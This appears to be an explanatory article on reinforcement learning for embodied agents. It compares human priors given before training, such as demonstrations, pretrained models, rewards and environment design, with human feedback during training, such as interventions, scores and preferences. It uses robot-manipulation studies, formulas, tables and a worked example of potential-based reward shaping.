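# Human priors given before training versus human feedback given during training in reinforcement learning for embodied agents

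## What does it mean to bias an agent before or during training?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happens, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher scores. An embodied agent does this through a body, such as a robot arm, a legged machine or a simulated version of either. In principle the agent could start from nothing, but people nearly always help. Their help biases the agent, meaning that it makes the agent favour behaviours that its own experience has not yet singled out. People can help before training starts, for instance by recording themselves doing the task or by writing the rule that scores it. They can also help during training, by taking control of the agent, scoring what they see or picking the better of two attempts.

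It is hard to tell whether giving an agent human help before training rather than during it makes a difference, mostly because experiments that change the timing tend to change other things too.

### A robot arm and a memory card

Luo, Xu and colleagues used their system, HIL-SERL, to train a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). HIL-SERL illustrates each of the basic terms.

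The *state* is what the agent observes at one moment. It consists of images from two cameras on the arm's wrist, plus the position, velocity and contact forces at the arm's tip. The *action* is a command of six numbers, three for movement and three for rotation, which the agent issues ten times a second. The *reward* is 1 when the card sits fully in the slot and 0 otherwise. The *policy*, π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from the state, and here it is a neural network. One attempt, called an episode, lasts at most 100 steps (ten seconds).

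The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode and counts later ones for less. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard statement of the goal, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here τ is an episode that the policy produces, H is its length, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.97. If the only reward comes at step t, the return is 0.97^t, so the return is about 0.23 for a success after 4.8 seconds and about 0.08 for a success after 8.3 seconds. A failed attempt has a return of 0. The agent therefore gains by succeeding more often and sooner, although nobody wrote a rule about speed.

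An untrained agent almost never receives a reward like this. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates the problem with a chain of N states, where one of two actions moves the agent forward and only the last state gives a reward. An agent that picks actions at random reaches the end with probability 2^−(N−1), which is one attempt in 1,024 with 11 states and about one in a million with 21. At ten seconds per attempt, a robot would need about four months of uninterrupted practice to expect a single success on the 21-state chain. Until it succeeds, every return is zero, so it cannot tell which actions are better.

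The chain is harder than a robot arm's task in one way, because an arm that drifts off course can drift back, and easier in another, because the arm must choose six continuous numbers rather than one of two buttons. When Luo and colleagues removed all demonstrations and corrections, the real robot still scored 0% on the memory card task and on the two other tasks where they tried this.

A little human knowledge can make a hard task much easier to learn. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) used one recording of a person playing a video game to choose where each of the agent's attempts began. The agent started right beside the goal, and the starting point moved back along the recording as the agent improved. The agent was not rewarded for copying the player. On a toy problem shaped like a chain of length N, this method reduced the growth in practice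 needed from roughly 2^N to roughly N². For N = 20, 2^N is about a million and N² is 400.

### The test that separates the two routes

Human help is *online human feedback* if the human signal can depend on what the current policy does. Otherwise, it is an *offline human prior*, meaning knowledge that people fixed before the agent started practising.

We can apply the test by supposing that a much worse policy replaced the one in training. HIL-SERL began training on memory-card insertion with 20 demonstrations, recordings of a person doing the task by remote control. Those recordings would not change. During practice, an operator also watched the arm and took over with a 3D mouse when it went wrong. These corrections would change, because a worse policy goes wrong at other moments and in other places.

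*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest match to this test in the literature. One of its nine dimensions of feedback, "target actuality", separates feedback on behaviour a person has observed from feedback on hypothetical behaviour. In the paper's formal version, observed behaviour comes from the policy's own attempts during training, while demonstrations and general rules may not be connected to any particular policy.

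People's feedback depends on the learner's policy as well as the action they are judging. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), users trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. Some users first saw the dog behave badly, while others saw it behave passably or well. Feedback on the first step of the final episode tended to be positive after bad behaviour and negative otherwise. A score given during training therefore partly reflects the learner's earlier behaviour, so a learning rule can go wrong if it treats the score as a fixed rating of the action.

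The table sorts the main forms by this test.

| Route | Form | What people supply | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline human prior | Demonstration | A recording of a person performing the task | The starting policy, the training data or the starting states |
| Offline human prior | Pretrained model | Data and labels, often from other tasks | How the agent processes images or instructions; sometimes the whole starting policy |
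| Offline human prior | Reward function | A scoring rule, or labelled examples of success | What the agent maximises |
| Offline human prior | Designed environment | Starting positions, limits on movement, a simulator | Which states the agent meets |
| Online human feedback | Intervention | Control of the body during the agent's own attempt | The states reached and the actions in the training data |
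| Online human feedback | Evaluative feedback | A positive or negative score for behaviour just seen | The reward, or the policy directly |
| Online human feedback | Preference comparison | A choice of the better of two pieces of behaviour | A learned reward |

Real systems combine biases from different rows. Besides its 20 demonstrations, the memory-card robot had an image network pretrained on labelled photographs, a controller that limits contact forces, and a coordinate frame centred on the arm's starting pose, which helps the policy work when the board moves. All of these are human priors, but descriptions of a system as "learning from corrections" tend to omit them.

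Published labels don't help much either, because surveys define "interactive" differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reserves "interactive and online" for feedback other than demonstrations. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) counts both demonstrations and hand-coded scoring functions as interactive. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) comes closer to the test. For feedback in natural language, it separates instructions that people write beforehand from communication while the agent learns.

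### Cases that look like both

A success classifier trained before practice begins is an offline human prior, even though its output varies with what the policy does, as feedback would. For the memory-card robot, the team spent about five minutes before training collecting some 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and trained a classifier that told them apart with 97% accuracy on this task. During practice the classifier, rather than a person, issued the reward, so the human judgements behind the reward were complete before the first attempt. *PAKT* (2026), a method in which people can correct a robot by guiding it by hand, also uses a learned classifier, which gives a reward of 1 when its confidence passes 0.85, while people supply the live corrections.

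When a person replaces the classifier, the reward labels are online human feedback. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) has an operator label each attempt a success or failure, on the grounds that image classifiers are unreliable for fine manipulation where the view is partly blocked. *RLIF* (2023) also uses online feedback, taking its reward from the person's interventions by giving a negative score to the step just before each one. If someone notices during training that a classifier is rewarding a half-seated card and adds new labelled images, those images are online feedback too, even though the original thousand are not.

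People can give feedback during training without watching the robot live. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which people compared clips of one to two seconds from the policy's recent attempts while the policy continued to practise. Their answers were used, also in parallel, to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts human judgements and serves as the reward. The answers arrived late, but they count as feedback given during training because they concerned the policy's recent behaviour. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), people do the same task, but the clips come from a fixed dataset. Those preferences are a prior because no change in the policy could alter the questions or the answers.

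Feedback that people give once, early in training, and that the learner then keeps using falls between these two cases. *CueLearner* (2025) trains a model of the human trainer from feedback on a starting policy, and can then reuse that model without asking the trainer for more. It can also collect new feedback on the improved actions and retrain. Only the second approach stays online, because the first keeps relying on feedback about a policy the agent no longer uses. From then on, that feedback acts as a prior, though an unusual one because it came from judgments of the agent's own behavior.

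Human data collected in rounds counts as feedback only if it responds to the robot's behavior. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), people supervise a robot and intervene when it errs, and the policy updates only between rounds. The interventions are still online human feedback because they respond to the robot's mistakes, though they take effect after a long delay. Operators also took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions. A team that records 50 more demonstrations every Monday without checking how the robot performs is adding to the prior. If the team first watches the robot fail with tilted cards and then records insertions of tilted cards, it is giving feedback, even though each recording looks like any other demonstration.

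The test classifies the human signal but doesn't determine how the learner uses it. A person can give feedback during training, and the learning rule can still handle it exactly like a demonstration. HIL-SERL stores every correction in the same buffer as the original demonstrations, and *OHP-RL* (2026) criticises systems of this type for treating interventions mainly as more recorded data.

### Practice, response and recorded data

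The word "online" can be confusing here because it has two unrelated uses. In *online reinforcement learning*, the agent practises, which means it acts, collects new experience and learns from it. In *online human feedback*, a person responds to the agent. In *offline learning*, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and collects nothing new. Levine and colleagues distinguish this from off-policy learning, which people often confuse with it. An off-policy agent practises, but it also learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes attempts by its own older policies. HIL-SERL is off-policy and draws half of each training batch from its buffer of demonstrations and corrections and half from its buffer of practice.

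An agent can learn through online reinforcement learning without online human feedback. In one variant of the memory-card study, the agent received 200 demonstrations, practised on the robot and collected rewards from the classifier, but nobody corrected it. *SERL* (2024), the predecessor of HIL-SERL, works this way by design. People can also give online feedback to an agent that doesn't use reinforcement learning. In HG-DAgger, an older method, people take over from the policy when it performs poorly, but the policy then learns by behaviour cloning, which is supervised prediction of the person's actions and uses no reward. *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) starts with an agent trained entirely on a fixed dataset and brings people in only once it is deployed.

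### Three outcomes and two budgets

Human help could improve an agent in several respects, and a method that does well on one may do badly on another.

*Sample efficiency* is how little practice in the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. A claim about sample efficiency has to name that level, because a method that reaches 50% success quickly may be slow to reach 95%.

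*Generalisation* is performance on objects, places, starting states or tasks absent from training. The memory-card robot trained from starting positions that varied over 4 cm in each horizontal direction and 6 degrees of rotation. Success within that range is weak evidence that the robot would succeed on a different motherboard.

*Alignment* is how closely the agent's behaviour matches what the people who set the task want, including what the reward leaves out. Suppose the arm learned to hold the card at an angle that the classifier mistakes for a full insertion. The arm would score very well on return and sample efficiency, but the computer would not boot because the card was not fully inserted.

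These outcomes must be weighed against the environment steps and human time they require. *Environment steps* are the actions the agent takes while practising. The memory-card run used 32,000, which at ten per second is about 53 minutes of motion in a 90-minute session. *Human time* is the hours people spend demonstrating, designing, watching, judging and correcting. Increasing one can reduce the other. An attentive operator can spare the robot hours of fruitless practice, and leaving the robot to practise all night can reduce the operator's work. If a result reports only one of these measures, a reduction in it may therefore have come from an increase in the other.

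In the memory-card experiments, the agent reached 48% success with 200 demonstrations and no corrections, and 100% with 20 demonstrations plus live corrections. The 52-point gap reflects the combined effect of differences in timing, in which states the human data cover, and in the amount of human work. If a demonstration takes ten seconds, 200 of them take about 33 minutes, whereas the other condition needed about three minutes of demonstrations and then an operator to supervise a run of an hour and a half. Recording the 200 demonstrations also took some 20,000 robot steps, which are not included in a count of the agent's own practice.

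The same study includes a much cleaner comparison, in which Luo and colleagues ran HG-DAgger for the same number of episodes as reinforcement learning and aimed for a similar number of interventions in each. HG-DAgger reached 29%, against 100% for reinforcement learning. People gave the same kind of live correction in both conditions, so timing does not explain the gap, and the learning rule is the most likely cause.

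More recent work controls data and interaction budgets more carefully. *UniIntervene++* (2026) compares methods on five real-robot tasks, with the same prior data and robot interaction budget where applicable. It reports the success rate alongside the human intervention rate, which counts the steps under human control. This is better than reporting success alone, but it omits time spent watching, so an operator who supervises for an hour and steers for three minutes adds only those three minutes.

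## How do demonstrations and other recorded data shape an agent before it practises?

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. Given N recorded pairs of a state s and the person's action a, training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimise this loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

π_θ(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the policy gives to the person's action. If the robot chose among a few buttons, the loss would be 0.11 when the policy gave a probability of 0.9 to the button the person pressed, and 4.6 when it gave that button 0.01. Training therefore changes the policy most where it was unlikely to do what the person did. But robot commands are usually continuous numbers. If the policy predicts a bell curve of fixed width around one command, minimising the loss means minimising the squared distance between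 that command and the recorded one.

This loss doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, so a fumbled grasp counts as much as the push that finally seats the card. Squared distance also works poorly when demonstrations disagree. If one operator steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the command with the smallest average error steers straight into it. Small errors can also carry the policy into states that nobody recorded, where it makes larger ones. Even so, behaviour cloning "remains the backbone of modern manipulation learning", according to *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026).

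After the agent starts to practise, the recordings can still influence it in several ways, which differ mainly in how easily the agent can depart from the recorded behaviour.

### A starting policy with a fading pull

An agent can start practising with the cloned policy. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, using a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints that had to move a ball, hammer a nail, open a door and turn a pen. They used 25 demonstrations per task, most of which a person recorded in virtual reality with a sensor glove.

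The cloned policies usually failed by themselves. The hammering policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The recordings did contain the swing, but the policy could not use that information until it could hold the hammer, and by then the cloning stage was over. So the team's method, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), keeps the demonstrations in every update:

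$$g = \sum_{(s,a)\in \text{practice}} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{(s,a)\in \text{demos}} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,w_k$$

$$w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^{k} \times \max A$$

The sum over practice is ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, where the advantage A(s, a) is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. The sum over demonstrations is the behaviour cloning gradient, which penalises the policy for giving the person's actions a low probability. Its weight w_k shrinks with each round of practice k. After 52 rounds, when the ball task reached 90% success, the factor 0.95^k had fallen to about 7% of its starting value.

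Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never learned three of the four tasks when it was rewarded only for finishing them. It did learn them, slowly, with a shaped reward, a detailed scoring rule that people wrote to give credit for partial progress. Moving the ball took 98 hours of simulated robot time, against 5.8 with DAPG. The hammer task took 50 hours against 6.1, and the door task took 16.2 against 4.7. The paper's reported speedup of up to 30 times applies only to the pen task (96 hours against 3.3). The demonstrations for that task came from a program already trained by reinforcement learning, because people found it hard to turn the pen without a sense of touch. On the tasks with human demonstrations, DAPG was between 3.5 and 17 times faster.

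Both methods in this comparison used a human prior given before training, one as recordings and the other as a scoring rule. The saving therefore reflects the kind of human knowledge used, not when it was given. The hours above also exclude the work of wearing the glove or tuning the rule.

DAPG's policies handled changes in the ball's size and weight better than policies trained with the shaped reward, but their performance depended on where they had practised. In a pilot for *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), a DAPG policy that practised on a strip of table 0.3 m wide succeeded over 95% of the time there, but only 69% of the time on a strip 0.5 m wide. The 2017 DAPG experiments were all in simulation, and *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used the method on physical hardware.

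### A learned correction on a frozen base

Residual reinforcement learning never changes the prior at all. The robot's command is the sum of a fixed base policy's output and a learned correction:

$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(s) + \pi_\theta(s)$$

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) added a learned correction to an engineer-written controller for a real robot arm, which had to insert a block between two standing blocks without toppling them. With the standing blocks straight, the controller alone succeeded in all 20 attempts, so the correction had no room to raise the success rate. With the blocks misaligned, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and the corrected version succeeded in 15 of 20 after less than three hours of training. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) also found, on six simulated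 tasks, that learning a correction to a flawed controller worked where learning from scratch was slow or failed.

Neither of those experiments started from a cloned policy. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces how later systems replaced the controller with one. In one of these, *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025), the correcting network receives both the state and the frozen policy's proposed command. The approach works with any base policy, regardless of its internal design, and limiting the size of the correction keeps early practice close to behaviour that already partly works. But a tight limit also restricts what practice can repair. If the base policy drives the arm towards the wrong slot at 10 mm per step, a correction of at most 2 mm per step cannot reverse the arm's direction.

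### Recordings in the replay buffer

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, dropped the cloning stage, the penalty and the frozen base. Their method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), treats recordings as experience the agent might have had itself.

1. Put the recorded steps in one buffer, each with its state, action, reward and next state, and leave another buffer empty for practice. Give random starting values to the policy and to ten critics. A critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.
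2. Let the policy take one action, and store the result in the practice buffer.
3. Draw a batch, half from the recordings and half from practice.
4. For each step in the batch, compute the target y = r + γ min Q′(s′, a′). Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy would choose there, and Q′ is a slowly updated copy of a critic. The minimum runs over one or two randomly chosen copies, and taking the lower of two guards against optimism.
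5. Move every critic towards the target. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times for each action the robot takes.
6. Shift the policy towards actions that the critics, on average, score highly, and return to step 2.

If a demonstration ends with a reward of 1, its last step gets a high target, the step before it gets a slightly lower one, and repeated updates carry the value back to the start of the recording. The critics can therefore rank states usefully before the policy first succeeds.

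The fixed half-and-half split matters because a shared buffer dilutes the demonstrations. The memory-card robot might have had 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each. After 32,000 steps of practice, these would make up 6% of a shared buffer but still half of every RLPD batch. A large store of mediocre recordings causes the reverse problem in a shared buffer, where it outnumbers the agent's new experience. In Ball and colleagues' experiments, starting a shared buffer with such a store helped the agent early but held it back later. The exact split made little difference as long as each batch included some experience from practice.

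RLPD can surpass the demonstrator because the policy's objective does not reward imitation. For each recorded step, the critics learn from the actual result of the person's action, but their target value is calculated as if the current policy chose all later actions. Suppose a person seats the memory card in 8.3 seconds and the policy finds a way by chance to do it in 4.8. Discounting gives the faster attempt nearly three times the return, so the critics learn to assign higher values to its actions, whereas behaviour cloning alone would keep reproducing the slower attempt.

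This freedom is risky because the critics must score actions that neither the person nor the robot has tried. An overestimate for one action feeds into the next training target, and the estimates can keep growing. Ball and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each critic so that |Q(s, a)| cannot exceed the size of the final layer's weights. On three simulated hand tasks, they cut the prior data from 500 recordings to the 22 that came from people, and RLPD still beat the best earlier method. Without the normalisation, it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

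Across 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the strongest earlier methods, by up to 2.5 times on door opening. No condition included live feedback, and the methods differed mainly in how the learner used its recordings, so the improvement is due to the learning rule. *SERL* applied this rule to real robots, and the rule is also the source of HIL-SERL's half-and-half batches.

### Whose demonstrations?

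RLPD can tolerate poor recordings because the reward shows which ones led to good results. Behaviour cloning has no such check, so it matters much more who made the recordings. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a study known as robomimic, measured this effect. It used remote-control recordings from one experienced operator and from a separate set of six operators, two of them good, two adequate and two inexperienced. The table gives success rates for cloned policies, with and without a memory of earlier observations, on a simulated task of placing a square nut on a rod.

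| Demonstrations of the nut task | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 300 from all six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 from the two good operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 from the two inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| The last two sets together (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% |

With the number of demonstrations held at 100, changing the operators moved the memoryless policy by 37 points. Adding the inexperienced operators' recordings to the good ones cost that policy 12 points, but the policy with memory *gained* 7. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites robomimic as showing that removing the worst demonstrations can improve a policy a lot. On this task, that advice seems to suit only the learner without memory. (The percentages are also flattering in absolute terms, because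 each is the best score reached at any point in training, which a team with a real robot could rarely afford to look for.)

The source of the data also changed how the learning methods ranked. On a task of moving a drinks can between bins, an offline reinforcement learning method called BCQ beat memoryless cloning, 75% to 65%, when partly trained programs had produced the data. With the six people's data, BCQ lost, 63% to 86%. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people, unlike such programs, don't act only on what is in front of them. A person may pause because of something that happened two seconds earlier, and a learner given only the current state can't connect the pause to its cause.

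Recent work has mostly shifted to selecting recordings automatically. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) starts from the finding that collecting more demonstrations can make a policy worse even when all of them succeed, and develops a measure of variety for pruning a dataset. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* concludes that scores computed from the actions alone, such as smoothness, miss the structural defects that damage a cloned policy, so smoothness may be a poor guide to which recordings are harmful.

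The advice to record varied data is compatible with the advice in *TacMind* (2026) to use consistent strategies and short, smooth movements, if the states vary and the actions stay consistent. For example, an operator should start with the card in many different positions but approach the slot the same way each time. Failures and recoveries are an exception. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that data consisting only of successes may lack them, so a model trained on it has no examples of what happens after a slip.

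### Pretraining on many robots and tasks

A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends behaviour cloning to many tasks. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text to describe pictures and follow instructions. They then train it on demonstrations from many robots doing many tasks. Much as in single-task behaviour cloning, the model learns to predict what the operator did, given the camera images and a written instruction. The robots need a shared format for actions. Joint angles would mean different things on different arms, so developers often use the gripper's movement, its rotation and whether it opens or closes. Finally, they fine-tune the model on demonstrations from the robot and task they care about.

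Pretraining helps later practice mainly by improving the robot's first attempts, because a policy that already reaches for the object named in the instruction will sometimes earn a reward. It also mixes data from web pages, other robots and other operators, so it is hard to attribute what the robot has learned to any one group of people.

The data for that last stage need not come from people either. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) freezes a VLA and trains small residual policies for individual tasks. It records these policies taking over from states the VLA tends to reach and completing the task, then fine-tunes the VLA on the recordings. This gave better results on the training tasks than human remote-control data did, and kept the human data's benefit for other tasks. This is probably because the recordings cover the VLA's own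 mistakes, which an expert's recordings seldom do. People usually seek this coverage through live corrections, but here reinforcement learning supplied it without a person watching.

### ERA separates prior data from practice

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, measured separately what prior data and later practice contribute. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on two simulated benchmarks. In EB-ALFRED, the agent does household tasks by choosing high-level actions such as finding a towel. In EB-Manipulation, it controls a robot arm with seven-number commands. They kept two groups of tasks, testing common sense and spatial awareness, out of training.

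The prior stage is supervised learning on three types of data:

- *Trajectory-augmented priors* add written reasoning to each step of existing recordings (913 for EB-ALFRED and 622 for EB-Manipulation). GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, wrote a description of the scene, a reflection on what had happened so far and a plan. Its descriptions of the arm's scenes were often wrong, so there the team generated descriptions from the simulator's own data.
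- *Environment-anchored priors* are exercises about the same environment that don't require acting in it. For EB-ALFRED, the model fills in a missing action or puts a shuffled sequence back in order. For the arm, it matches objects to coordinates and answers questions such as which one is leftmost.
- *External knowledge priors* come from elsewhere, and consist of 10,000 general reasoning examples for EB-ALFRED and 11,413 spatial reasoning examples for EB-Manipulation.

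In the online stage, the agent practises in the simulator and learns by reinforcement learning. It uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far one update can move the policy. Written rules compute the reward from whether the agent succeeds, when it reaches each subgoal for the first time, and bonuses or penalties for particular behaviour, such as a penalty for an impossible action. People fixed those rules in advance and give the agent no feedback while it practises.

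The table shows success on the held-out tasks after the prior stage and again after practice.

| Prior data | EB-ALFRED, priors only | EB-ALFRED, with practice | EB-Manipulation, priors only | EB-Manipulation, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | – | 0% |
| Raw recordings | 32.0% | 36.0% | 7.3% | 21.9% |
| Raw + external | 35.0% | 46.0% | 18.8% | 27.1% |
| Raw + environment | 39.0% | 42.0% | 9.4% | 22.9% |
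| Augmented | 37.0% | 49.0% | 26.1% | 35.5% |
| Augmented + external | 44.0% | 55.0% | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| Augmented + environment | 47.0% | 60.0% | 32.3% | 43.8% |

Practice without any prior achieved nothing. On EB-ALFRED, compared with training on raw recordings alone, better priors added 15 points, practice added 4, and the two together added 28, so practice helped more when the agent began with better data. For the robot arm, practice helped less with better data, adding 14.6 points after training on raw recordings and 11.5 after training on the best mixture. Chen and colleagues report correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 between scores before and after practice, so agents that started better tended to finish better.

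The amount of data doesn't explain the pattern. On EB-ALFRED, the environment exercises added about 48,000 examples and raised the final score by 6 points, while adding written reasoning to the same 913 recordings raised it by 13.

The gain from practice also depended on the reward and on how credit was assigned. With a reward only for success, the final score on EB-ALFRED's held-out tasks was 46%, no better than the 47% before practice. With the full reward but the usual way of assigning credit, which values each word of the agent's output separately, the score was 48%. ERA reached 60% only with both the written subgoals and a single value for each whole turn. So most of the apparent benefit of practice came from the reward rules, which are another human prior, and from the learning rule that used them.

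Over all tasks, seen and held-out, practice raised ERA from 56.0% to 65.2% on EB-ALFRED and from 40.0% to 48.3% on EB-Manipulation.

### Human knowledge by way of foundation models

GPT-4o's reasoning brings human knowledge into ERA indirectly, through text and images that people made for other purposes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors*, had earlier tried to get nearly everything from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. On a real robot arm, GPT-4V wrote code that proposed actions, and it also judged from the final image whether the attempt had succeeded. Another model, VIP, estimated from images how close the arm was to its goal.

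The agent's policy learned from all three signals while staying near the proposed actions and imitating its own successes. After at most an hour of practice per task, it averaged a success rate of 86% across five tasks, including opening a door and unscrewing a bottle cap. GPT-4V's code alone averaged 22%, and reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward got 0%. Each figure is based on only ten trials per task, but practice produced the large gap between 22% and 86%. For instance, the code pulled at the door without a firm hold on the handle, and the agent learned to secure the handle first.

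A demonstration takes an operator's time for each new task, but it shows commands that worked on a particular robot. A foundation model can propose actions for a new task in moments, but they may not suit the robot. In simulation, Ye and colleagues found that the agent coped when 20% of the proposed actions pointed the wrong way and struggled at 50%, and that removing the success signal harmed performance most.

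People still wrote the prompts and the basic skills that GPT-4V's code called, such as grasping and releasing. For the simulated tasks, they also fine-tuned a video model on ten example videos per task. In a check of 20 attempts per task, GPT-4V judged every attempt correctly on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, watering a plant, it accepted 25% of the failures as successes because it could not reliably identify which way the spout was pointing.

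## How do rewards and environments carry human knowledge?

Much of what ERA's agent gained from practice came from a reward that people wrote. The reward is one of several choices a designer makes when turning a job into something an agent can practise, and each choice leaves the agent less to discover. The examples below are from the memory-card task, except the one on task order.

| Design choice | Example | What the agent need not discover |
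|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 for a fully seated card, otherwise 0 | What counts as finished |
| Starting states | The arm begins in a small area the team chose | How to reach that area |
| Order of tasks | A robot hand learns to turn a pen to any angle, then to spin it | Which skill to build first |
| Range of variation | The start varies by 4 cm and 6 degrees | Which differences matter |
| Observations | Wrist cameras, arm position and contact forces | Where to look |
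| Action space | Movement and rotation of the arm's tip | Which joints move the tip |
| Low-level controller | Software that limits contact forces | How hard it may safely push |
| Resets | The card and arm return to their places after an attempt | How to recover a dropped card |

Some of these choices contain considerable engineering insight. For instance, Luo and colleagues centre the arm's coordinate frame on its starting pose and randomise that pose. For the policy, starting 2 cm further left is much like having the board 2 cm further right, so the team can train the robot to handle a moved board without moving the board.

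The action space also reflects the designer's judgement about the task. If each of the arm's six command numbers could take only three values, the agent would have 729 possible commands at each step. Fixing the three rotations would leave 27. The agent would probably learn faster, but the arm could never straighten a tilted card. A bad action space is harder to overcome than a bad demonstration, because an agent with a reward can learn to outperform the demonstrator but cannot issue a command that the designer removed.

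The right controller depends on the task too. For work involving contact, Luo and colleagues used one safe enough for the agent to try random actions. For fast movements, such as flipping an object in a pan, their policy commanded forces directly so the arm could accelerate.

### Paying for progress without paying for circles

A shaped reward, which gives credit for partial progress, can greatly raise an agent's success rate. *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards on 12 simulated tabletop tasks. Agents averaged 17% success when rewarded only for finishing and 74% with the detailed rewards that came with the tasks. People had fixed both kinds of reward before training, so the difference comes from how much information the rewards contained.

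But shaping can change which behaviour is best. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and not penalised for the rest.

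Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use small numbers to illustrate the problem. In a simplified version, the bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. Riding straight there therefore scores −3 + 100 = 97.

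If the designer adds a naive bonus of 3 points for every move between positions that brings the bicycle closer to the goal, a forward move earns 2 points after the 1-point penalty for moving, and a backward move loses 1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 point. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, so it always gains by putting off the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns this bonus on top of the original reward:

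$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot affect. Every policy's return from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

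For the bicycle, let the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let the goal also have 9. With no discounting (γ = 1), a forward move still gains a bonus of 3, but a backward move now loses 3. Every ride that reaches the goal collects a total bonus of 9 − 0 = 9, whatever route it takes.

| Ride | No bonus | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
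| One step forward and back first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps forward and back first | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The goal's potential isn't zero here, but this does no harm because all three rides end at the goal. A nonzero final potential matters more when a time limit cuts an attempt short. With the memory-card robot's discount of 0.97 and limit of 100 steps, about 5% of the final state's potential would remain in the sum, slightly favouring attempts that stop near the goal. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off removes this effect.

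Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

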